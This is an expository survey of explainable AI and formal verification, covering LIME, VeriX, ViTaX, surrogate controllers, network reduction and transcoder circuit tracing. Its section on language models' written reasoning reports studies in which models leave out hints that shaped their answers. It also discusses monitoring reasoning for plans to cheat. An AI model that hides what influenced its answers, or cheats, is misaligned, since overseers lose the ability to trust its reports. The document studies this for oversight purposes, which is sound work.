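Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this effect in November 2026. The test network separated two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Burger chose 50 inputs close to the decision boundary, fitted a logistic surrogate around each using 3,000 random perturbations, and tested it on 4,500 new ones:

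| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogate's error near the explained input was twice its overall error, because most test points were far away, where it fitted better. At the explained inputs, its probability was off by 0.19 on average. The effect was this large partly because the perturbations had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, while the crescents together measure only about 3 by 1.5, and because surrogates are hardest to fit near a curved boundary. But the same problem can occur whenever error is averaged over a whole neighbourhood.

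Burger also tested LIME on a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that used census data. Redrawing the perturbations from the same pool of real records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of explanations. Shuffling the features independently changed it in 20%, although the surrogates' mean squared error was almost the same (0.0066 compared with 0.0064). Two surrogates can therefore match a model about equally well and still disagree about which feature mattered most. LIME's own way of generating perturbations changed the top feature in 90% of explanations and increased the error to 0.017.

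Some perturbations are also impossible. In a separate test on five census features, adding Gaussian noise gave 73% of the altered records an impossible value, usually a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, so noise makes each one negative half the time and at least one negative three quarters of the time. A surrogate that fits such records well may have fitted the model's behaviour on people who cannot exist. LIME's own generator violated physical limits in only 0.2% of cases, but that test used different features, which excluded capital gains and losses.

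### Explanations with a proof

A formal explanation is a set of input features that provably fixes the prediction. As long as those features keep their values, no change to the others, within a stated limit, can alter the prediction. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, describe a tool called VeriX that finds such sets with an ordinary neural network verifier. Each feature outside the set may change by up to ε. The procedure has four steps:

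1. Rank the features from least to most influential, by changing each one separately and recording how the network's confidence responds.
2. Take the next feature. Ask the verifier whether the prediction can change if this feature and all those already marked irrelevant vary by up to ε, while the rest stay fixed.
3. If the prediction cannot change, mark the feature as irrelevant. Otherwise add it to the explanation and keep the verifier's counterexample.
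4. Repeat until every feature is either irrelevant or in the explanation.

Suppose the example network approves a loan if its output is at least 0.5, and ε is 0.3. The network approves the loan at (0.6, 0.4). VeriX first lets x₁ vary from 0.3 to 0.9 while x₂ stays at 0.4. The output never falls below 0.7, so x₁ is irrelevant. VeriX then lets x₂ vary as well, from 0.1 to 0.7. The output at (0.6, 0.1) is 0.2, so the network refuses the loan. This makes x₂ the explanation and (0.6, 0.1) the counterexample. If ε were 0.6, x₁ could fall to 0, where the output is only 0.4, so both features would be in the explanation.

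If the verifier is sound, the explanation fixes the prediction. If the verifier is also complete, no single feature can be dropped from the explanation. A smaller explanation with different features may still exist, because the result depends on the order in which VeriX tries the features. An incomplete verifier produces explanations that are still valid but may be larger than necessary. With bound propagation alone, the average explanation for handwritten digits grew from 181 pixels to 331.

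Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with LIME and with Anchors, which picks out segments of an image that are almost sufficient for the prediction, judging by samples. These are the average sizes and times per image:

| Method | Digits (784 pixels): size | Time | Traffic signs (1,024 pixels): size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
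| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

The guarantee allowed each remaining pixel to change by up to 5% for digits but only 0.5% for traffic signs. Wu and colleagues also overlaid each Anchors explanation on other images 1,000 times, and only 37% of the digit explanations and 15% of the traffic sign explanations preserved the prediction every time. They list VeriX at 100%, but that figure comes from the proof, which covers much smaller changes than swapping the background.

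VeriX is slow because it calls the verifier once for every pixel. On convolutional networks, with ε at 3%, one explanation took 83 minutes for a digit and 3.6 hours for a traffic sign.

The explanations often include pixels that people would ignore. For a handwritten 1, many of the pixels in the explanation were black background, because ink there could have turned the digit into a 2, a 5 or an 8. A reviewer who expects the explanation to trace the digit might mistake this for a fault.

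A small explanation does not show that a network's reasoning is good. If the network is locally robust at an input, every feature is irrelevant, so the explanation is empty. A network that gives every image the same label would have an empty explanation for every image.

### Targeted and concept-based explanations

VeriX guards against a change to any other label, although some mistakes are far more dangerous than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, a tool that lets the user name one dangerous alternative, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the dangerous label. It then searches for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by ε without that score reaching the score for the correct label. The search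 repeatedly halves the range of possible lengths, so it needs about ten verifier calls for an image of 1,000 pixels, where VeriX would need 1,000.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, ViTaX took 12 seconds for a digit and 47 for a traffic sign, compared with 700 and 1,536 for VeriX. Its sets were also much smaller, with 121 pixels compared with 472 for digits and 31 compared with 765 for traffic signs. A smaller set means a stronger guarantee for VeriX, which holds the pixels in its set fixed and lets the others vary. ViTaX lets the pixels in its set vary and holds the others fixed, so a smaller set means that the guarantee covers fewer changes, although Wang and colleagues count small size as an advantage. A less precise verifier also makes the ViTaX set smaller, because it proves less.

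The guarantee does not cover changes to the remaining pixels. When Wang and colleagues replaced those pixels with parts of images from the dangerous class, the traffic sign network switched to the dangerous label in 30% of trials. The guarantee also does not rule out other wrong labels, because their evaluation compared the correct label only with the dangerous one. The network could still label a stop sign "80 km/h" even with a proof ruling out "60 km/h".

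In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain decisions with concepts instead of pixels. They translate an image's activations into CLIP's space, as Mangal and colleagues did for their rules about wheels and ears. There they erase some of the concepts, then translate the result back and run the network's last layers on it. A set of concepts is sufficient if the label stays the same when they erase all the others. It is necessary, in their sense, if erasing it changes the label. They look for sets that would stop being sufficient or necessary if any concept were dropped.

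In their examples, the concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for some correctly classified ships, and "forest" for some deer. This is evidence against the reviewer's inference because it suggests that the network may reach the right answer from the background.

The formal guarantee is weaker than in VeriX. With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to erase, too many to check individually, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer. Under this assumption, which they support with experiments but do not prove, one run of the last layers is enough to check each set of concepts. The results also depend on how well the CLIP directions match their names and on which of three erasure methods they use.

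Explanations of this kind are rarely unique. One search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image for correctly classified cars. A reviewer shown one set might see only "wheels", while another set for the same image contains only background.

### What the proof leaves out

Unlike a saliency map or a LIME formula, a VeriX explanation needs no linking assumption, because the verifier analyses the network itself. Within the stated limits, the features in the explanation determine the prediction. Wu and colleagues state, however, that VeriX explains the network's prediction whether or not it is accurate.

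The example network breaks the earlier rule that its output must be at least 0.25 whenever x₁ = 1, since it returns 0 at (1, 0). VeriX would give x₂ as the reason the output is below 0.25, with a valid proof that the output stays at 0 when x₂ = 0 and x₁ is anywhere from 0.7 to 1.

In a more realistic case, Wu and colleagues explained a network that uses a 1,458-pixel camera image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. The explanations mostly marked the centreline and a more distant line, which looks reassuring. In one image the true distance was 1.75 metres and the network estimated 1.55. VeriX proves only that the estimate stays close to 1.55, so a person still has to decide whether an error of 20 centimetres is safe.

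Wu and colleagues also suggest that, because of the proof, modest brightness changes caused by the weather will not compromise taxiing. The proof does not support this, because it assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, and a change in the weather would probably alter every pixel. To cover the weather, an engineer would need a proof of local robustness in which all the pixels can vary.

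Formal explanations are better suited to finding faults than to ruling them out. If an explanation includes the watermark on an X-ray, the verifier also supplies an altered image on which the diagnosis changes, and an engineer can confirm this by running the network on it. If the explanation leaves the watermark out, the watermark has been shown to be irrelevant only for that X-ray and only for changes up to ε.

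### A theorem about completely faithful explanations

These methods explain one decision or one aspect of it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, asked in May 2026 whether a short explanation could capture everything an AI system does. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, in that correct outputs are hard to derive from the inputs.
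- The system performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a fixed program can compute the probability of every output from it, to any precision, which is perfect fidelity in the terms used here. The explanation doesn't have to reflect the system's internal steps, although they note that the theorem also applies if the internal states count as part of the output.

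They replace "people can understand it" with "it is short", since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They measure performance by the probability Q(y|x) that the system gives to the correct output y for an input x, and complexity by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, the theorem states that on average

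−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system.

The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can serve as part of a program that outputs y. Given the explanation, a computer can work out the probability of every output and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to pick out y. The combined program cannot be shorter than the shortest program that outputs y. Suppose C is 10,000 bits for a typical answer and −log Q is 2,000. Ignoring c, the explanation needs almost 8,000 bits, or about 1,100 characters of plain text.

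The bound can be modest, because a program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C is never much larger than the answer itself. For a classifier with ten labels, the theorem therefore requires almost nothing of an explanation of one decision. It can require more for systems that produce long texts or images. Even there, nobody can calculate the bound, because no algorithm can compute C in general. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and hypothesize that the environments of large AI systems are complex enough.

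They conclude that people who design AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem covers only explanations that capture the network's whole behaviour, so it does not measure how incomplete other explanations are. It also does not limit proofs of particular properties. For example, "The output is never negative" is a short, true statement about the example network, and it can settle a safety question without reproducing everything the network does.

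### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reviewers can read this reasoning as they would a saliency map, and conclude that the answer has a sound basis because the reasoning looks sound. Unlike a saliency map, the written reasoning may be part of the computation, because the model generates its answer afterwards and can draw on the text. But the model can also respond to something that the text omits.

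Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If helpful hints mostly led to correct answers, a reviewer reading the reasoning behind those answers would almost never learn about the hint.

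Young extended this kind of test to 12 models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One type appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and another hid information in the metadata. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. Young then checked how often the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint.

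The share of influential hints that models acknowledged in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to agreement with the user and 35.5% of "consistency" hints. The models all date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

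These rates also depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to agreement with the user, two of the methods agreed little more often than they would by chance. Classification is difficult partly because reasoning can mention a hint without stating that it affected the answer.

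Reviewers who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but the gap alone is weak evidence of that, because answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of its content. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines the gap further.

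Hint experiments test only one part of faithfulness, whether the written reasoning discloses an influence on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether the model relies on its written steps, by inserting errors into them and observing what the model writes next. It finds that this reliance varies with task difficulty and that models sometimes bypass a wrong step. When they do, the written step doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer, even if the answer is correct.

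Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring if it correlates with dangerous behaviour, even if it doesn't reflect the whole computation. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can act on that plan even if the model leaves out other reasoning. The argument supports checking the reasoning for warning signs, but not approving a decision because none appear.

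## Simpler models verified in the network's place

A local surrogate, such as LIME's formula, approximates a network around one decision. To verify a network that steers a vehicle, engineers need a surrogate that can replace the network for a whole journey, because every action changes the network's next input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists this feedback as a main difference from verifying an ordinary classifier.

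### Following a set of states through time

At each step of the loop, a camera turns the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, into an image. The controller turns the image into an action, and the laws of motion determine the next state from the current state and the action.

Reachability analysis tracks a whole set of starting states through this loop. The reachable set after t steps contains every state the vehicle could be in at that step, and the sequence of these sets is the reachable tube. If no set in the tube contains an unsafe state, no starting state in the original set leads to an accident within the steps the tube covers.

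Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and at each step a controller moves it by u = −x/2. If x starts between 1 and 2, it lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two. But a verifier that bounds x and u separately adds the range 1 to 2 for x to the range −1 to −0.5 for u, so it puts the new x between 0 and 1.5. The next step gives −0.75 to 1.5. The computed range gets 50% wider at every step, so after 20 steps it is more than 3,300 wide, while the true range is about a millionth wide. As with a single network, carrying formulas instead of ranges through the calculation reduces the error.

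A camera makes the problem much harder. No formula gives the image for each value of x, so a verifier cannot work out which images a set of states would produce. Even with a formula, the verifier would have to push ranges for thousands of pixels through a large network at every step, and the errors would compound as they do here.

### Small controllers that take the state directly

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, replace the image controller with several small networks that take the state as input and never see an image. Their image controllers have 10 or 12 convolutional layers, and the small ones have two layers of 20 neurons. The method has five steps:

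1. Run the image controller in a test facility where extra sensors record the true state behind each image. Train a small network to output the same action from the state alone. The training also limits how sharply the small network's output can change, because smoother networks give tighter bounds.
2. Compute the reachable tube of the small controller.
3. Start both controllers from the same random states and measure how far apart they drift.
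4. Widen the tube by a margin based on these measurements, and check that its last set lies inside the goal region.
5. Where the image controller succeeds in simulation but the proof fails, find the cause. If the margin is too large, divide the region of starting states and train a new small controller for each part. If the tube itself is too wide, retrain for a smoother network.

This applies the transfer rule over time, with a statistical margin instead of a worst-case error. A trajectory margin limits the distance between the states that the two controllers reach, and widens each finished set once. An action margin instead limits the difference between their actions, so it enters the calculation at every step. In the lane example, a trajectory margin of 0.1 widens the second set from 0.25–0.5 to 0.15–0.6, and an action margin of 0.1 widens it to 0.1–0.65.

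### A margin from 60 trial runs

Conformal prediction uses past errors to compute a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. It works whatever the shape of the error distribution, but the past errors and the new one must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

Geng and colleagues make 60 trial runs in each region of starting states. For a trajectory margin, the error Δ of a run is the largest distance between the two systems at any moment. They sort the k = 60 errors and choose a failure probability α of 0.05. The margin is the error with rank

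r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈61 × 0.95⌉ = 58,

which is the third largest. A new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 61 possible places among the old ones, so it stays within the margin with probability of at least 58/61, or about 95%. With fewer than 19 runs, r would exceed k and the margin would be infinite.

This guarantee covers one new run from a random start. Geng and colleagues claim more in their theorems, that with 95% probability the widened tube contains the image controller's runs from every start in the region. Their proof doesn't justify the step from a random start to all starts, and the stronger claim is false in general. Suppose the image controller goes badly wrong from 2% of the starts. The margin excludes these failures if at most two of the 60 trial runs hit them, which happens 88% of the time. The widened tube then has an 88% chance of missing some real runs,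 not 5%.

The final theorem has a similar problem, because it applies the same 95% to all regions together. One test system has 64 regions, and if each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 64 would be right only about 4% of the time. The result that holds is statistical. If the starting point is drawn at random in the same way as for the trial runs, the image controller stays inside the widened tube at least 95% of the time.

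### Results on three simulated systems

Geng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a car that must climb out of a valley, and a cart that balances a pole. They divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all ended in the goal region. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified:

| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart pole |
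|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction alone | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
| Trajectory margin, one small controller | 46.6% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Trajectory margin, several | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Action margin, one small controller | 6.0% | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| Action margin, several | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |

The first row uses sampled runs of the image controller without a surrogate. Verifying several small controllers with a trajectory margin adds 7 to 25 percentage points to the values in that row. Each system took about six hours and 14,000 to 50,000 verification runs.

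At least 96% of the cells that each method declared safe were truly safe, so the flaw in the theorems had little effect here. But the simulations are simple, with smooth motion, and ten runs per cell could miss a rare failure.

### A learned camera

Another approach, also used in the taxiing proof, keeps the image controller and replaces the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the generator's extra inputs for changes in the surroundings, because those inputs have no physical meaning and a verifier has to allow a wide range for each. Its learned camera is a network that produces exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state.

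The image-generating network is trained with two penalties. One penalises errors in pixels, with more weight on the pixels that change the controller's action when covered. The other penalises any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and on the real one. The second penalty matters a great deal in some cases, such as the mountain car, where it reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018. But if it outweighs the first by too much, the images get worse, and the network fits this one controller rather than the camera.

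To verify a large set of starting states, the tool divides it into cells and tries to prove for each cell that all its states satisfy the property or that all violate it. A cell can stay undecided because it contains states of both kinds or because the computed tube is too loose. The images caused 67% to 78% of the tubes' excess width on average, so when a cell's tube is too loose, the tool simulates one run from the centre of each half that a cut could produce, and cuts in the direction that changes the controller's actions most.

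Geng and colleagues compared the learned camera with a generator that has the extra inputs. Drift is the average gap between the simulated loop and the loop with the real camera, as a share of the range of each state variable:

| System | Drift, older generator | Drift, learned camera | Bounds narrower by a factor of | Starts left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 5.49% | 0.80% | 69 | 8.2% |
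| Mountain car | 3.52% | 0.07% | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 0.13% | 0.08% | 1.9 | 4.3% |
| Braking car | 5.26% | 4.45% | 3.8 | 55.6% |

The decided cells include those the tool proved to violate the property, so the last column does not give the share of unsafe starts. The results are weakest for the braking car, the only system with images from a driving simulator.

Like the taxiing proof, this one covers only generated images. It leaves out every real frame that differs from the image generated for the same state, whether because of a different shadow, rain on the lens, glare, sensor noise or another vehicle. The older generator allowed for some of this variation, so part of the gain in tightness comes from covering fewer images. The omission matters little in a simulation that always draws the same state the same way, but it matters more on a real road, which looks different every day.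 Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the learned camera, and name cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting as likely weak points. To extend the certificates to the real system, they suggest a statistical bound on the drift between that loop and the real one, similar to the trajectory margin of 2023.

### Reduction that encloses the original

Both methods train an imitation and then measure how good it is. Sound reduction instead builds a smaller network from the original in a way that guarantees its possible outputs include all of the original's. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) does this by merging neurons whose values barely vary within the input scope.

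Suppose that on every allowed input, one neuron outputs between 0.98 and 1 and another between 0.97 and 0.99. The next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1 and adds the results, so together they contribute between 0.97 and 1.03. The tool deletes both neurons and adds that range to the next layer as a constant. The reduced network returns a range that always includes the original's output, so a property proved for the reduced network also holds for the original, without separately measuring how closely the two match.

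The cost is precision, because the reduced network no longer records how the deleted neurons vary together. A tolerance δ controls the merging. Neurons merge if their outputs all lie within δ of a shared value. On a digit classifier with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, where each pixel could vary by 0.005, Ladner and Althoff found this trade-off:

| Tolerance δ | Neurons left | Proofs that still succeed |
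|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |

The tool starts with a very small network and restores neurons until the proof succeeds or it is back at the original, so a failed attempt only adds time. Other digit classifiers kept 5% to 15% of their neurons, and some classifiers of colour photographs kept about 10%. The ACAS Xu networks kept 61%, which reduced the time for one property from 7.4 to 4.2 seconds. Removing more neurons can make the result useless. An earlier method shrank these networks to 10 neurons, but Ladner and Althoff report that its output ranges had a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

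Each reduced network is valid only for the set of inputs it was built for. That set changes as a control loop runs, so Ladner and Althoff built a reduced quadrotor controller from a slightly enlarged reachable set, once the aircraft had nearly settled at its target height. They could reuse it for 60% of the remaining steps and returned to the original controller for the rest. Elboher and colleagues use the same kind of merging in their proof rule. But a reduced image network still takes images as input, so verification needs a model of the camera even when the reduction is sound.

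### High fidelity without an enclosure

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show that a high fidelity score can guarantee little when a policy's actions affect its later inputs. They trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that fly five drones over a 20-by-20 grid. On held-out data, tree and network chose the same action 97.9% of the time. At that rate, they disagree about four times in a 200-step flight, and any disagreement could change the rest of the flight.

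The worst-case bound adds the 2.1% error rate for each of the 200 steps to the 0.3% collision probability computed for the trees. This gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, close to the result for the trees and below their limit of 1%. The results may be close partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near each other.

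However, the simulation alone supports the claim about collisions, so the trees add little to it. They are more useful as a readable record of the policy. The computation for the trees also relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones it gives a collision probability of 0.41%, and Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from these estimates at 1.68 percentage points. They state that the total stays well below 1%, but the two figures add up to 2.09%.

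### Deploying the simple model

If the simple model flies the drone itself, it no longer matters how closely it matches a network. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify decision trees that serve as the controllers. A tree tests conditions such as "speed above 0.3" until it reaches a single action. Each test splits a box of states in two, so a verifier can find the action for every state without approximation. If the proof fails, the tool traces the failing states back to earlier ones and trains the tree further from there.

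On the mountain car, none of the 12 original trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every start. After at most five rounds of further training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that did, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. On the cart pole, no run produced a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suspect the score fell because the extra training stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. If so, the training schedule caused the loss, rather than the use of a tree. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that small trees trained directly can compete with trees extracted from neural networks.

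König and colleagues also examined three cart-pole trees extracted from neural networks with VIPER, a 2018 method whose original proof covered the first 10 steps. All three trees pass those 10 steps and score almost perfectly, but from some starts, two of them drop the pole or leave the track before step 200. For one tree, only 12 of 100 million random starts led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed the problem.

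Deploying the simple model in place of the network removes only the gap between the two. The proof still depends on a correct model of the vehicle's motion, and the simple model's inputs must be available in the real vehicle. A decision tree that takes position and speed as inputs cannot drive a car that has only a camera. Engineers would have to add sensors, or a second network that estimates the state from images, and the proof would not cover that network's errors.

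### When deployment differs from calibration

A conformal margin depends on new runs resembling the trial runs. Suppose the trial runs started uniformly across a region, but the deployed vehicle always starts in one quarter of it. The 5% of runs that may exceed the margin could all start in that quarter, where they would make up 20% of runs. If the vehicle always started in one twentieth of the region, every run could exceed the margin.

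Engineers can correct for this kind of change if they know how the starts will differ. If no start becomes more than four times as common, choosing α = 1.25% restores the 95% guarantee, but this requires at least 79 trial runs instead of 19. A weighted form of conformal prediction is less wasteful because it gives more weight to trial runs from starts that will be common in deployment. Neither correction works for fog if the trial runs took place in clear weather, because the same start produces different images and errors in fog. Engineers would need new trial runs in fog, with sensors that record the true state.

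Geng and colleagues tested their 2023 method by adding random noise to the state before the simulator drew each image. With several small controllers and a trajectory margin, the strongest noise in their table reduced the share of safe cells verified from 79% to 53% for the pendulum and from 72% to 42% for the mountain car. At least 97% of the cells declared safe were still safe. The fall in coverage suggests that the noise was already present during training or calibration, since noise added later could not have changed the verdicts. The test therefore shows that the method declares fewer cells safe when its data are noisy, but it does not show that an existing margin still holds when noise is added later.

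They propose, but did not try, two ways to reduce the dependence on independent samples. One is conformal prediction designed for time series. The other is to compare the two controllers exhaustively with a solver, which would replace the statistical margin.

For the drones, Farooq and Iqbal suggest verifying the same trees again with the new starting positions, without retraining them. This updates the result about the trees, but engineers would also have to remeasure the trees' 97.9% fidelity and rerun the simulated flights, since both used the old positions. Farooq and Iqbal also recommend monitoring during flight. A monitor for the image controllers could compare each action with the small controller's and warn when the gap exceeds an action margin. However, the small controller needs the true state, which a vehicle outside the test facility may be unable to measure.

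## Sparse replacement networks and circuits in language models

To study what a language model computes, researchers often fit a second, more readable network to one of its parts and examine that network instead. Only a few of the replacement network's units are active at a time, and people can often name what an active unit responds to, such as "legal citation". Ladner and Althoff point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that many published claims about a model's features, or about its circuits (connected parts that together produce some behaviour), therefore describe a replacement rather than the model itself.

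### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each one. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to this vector, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

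Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts. Concept A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0, 1) and C produces (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to A and C and the second to B and C, so neither has a simple name. If only one concept is present at a time, three new units can tell them apart:

a = ReLU(h₁ − 3h₂/4)
b = ReLU(h₂ − 4h₁/3)
c = ReLU(2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 2.5)

Each unit equals 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other two. The sum a(1, 0) + b(0, 1) + c(0.6, 0.8) then gives back the original activations.

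These formulas make up a small sparse autoencoder. The general form is

SAE(h) = D φ(E h + e) + d,

where the matrix E and vector e compute the new units, called features, and the matrix D and vector d rebuild h from them. The step φ is a ReLU or a stricter variant, such as TopK, which keeps only the K largest values. Training adjusts all four to minimise ‖h − SAE(h)‖², usually plus a penalty on active features. *Transcoders*, the other common type, have the same form but learn to output MLP(h) instead of h. An autoencoder therefore describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

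*Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the idea to decades of research on sparse coding. The idea depends on concepts rarely occurring together. If A and B are both present in the example, the activations are (1, 1), and the autoencoder computes the features as a = 0.25, b = 0 and c = 2.5. It gives a high value to C, which is absent, fails to detect B, and reconstructs the activations as (1.75, 2).

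Real replacements have thousands of features. One autoencoder for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 activations, and about 74 of them are active on a typical input. That is too many features to label by hand, so another language model reads the texts that activate each one and writes a description.

### Circuit tracing and the leftover error

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to follow a model's computation from prompt to output. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

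aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)
ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training brings each ŷₗ close to the real MLP output yₗ while keeping few features active.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When it replaced every MLP, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

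To study one prompt, researchers build a corrected version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed. They then add the transcoder's error at each layer back to its output, a correction that Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also describes. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, because a reconstruction plus its own error always equals the true value. Even a transcoder that output only zeros would match, so the size of the correction matters more than the match, which is no evidence that the features are right.

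Ameisen and colleagues show the corrections as "error nodes" in a graph of how tokens and features influence the output. Nothing leads into an error node, so a reader can't trace the computation back past one. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt through features, compared with 37% for ordinary single-layer transcoders. The full graphs are too large to read, so the team prunes them, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

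Unusual inputs produce larger errors. In one example, the model refused a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Fixing the attention patterns also limits what the graphs can explain. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked the right option.

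Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect reconstruction could come from a different mechanism than the original model's. They tested for this by strengthening or suppressing features in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

The cross-layer design can hide steps in the model's computation. On a prompt about capital cities, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder showed only features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but it omits an interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that may occur in the model. The sparsity penalty probably encourages such shortcuts, since one feature that writes to many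 layers tends to incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature labels, several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

### A certified bound on the difference

Researchers usually measure a replacement's error on ordinary text, but the error on other inputs can be larger. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff published what they believe are the first formal guarantees for replacement networks in large language models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose one word in each, and reworded the text before it while trying to preserve the meaning. At each layer, they recorded the chosen word's activations under every rewording and computed the smallest box containing them.

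They then built the kind of combined network that Xiang and Shao used for control networks, this time to bound the difference between the replacement and the part it imitates:

- for a transcoder, MLP(h) − TC(h)
- for an autoencoder, h − SAE(h)

The replacement is δ-equivalent if no entry of this difference is larger than δ anywhere in the box. An attack that searches the box for a large difference gives a lower bound on the smallest valid δ, and a verifier gives an upper bound.

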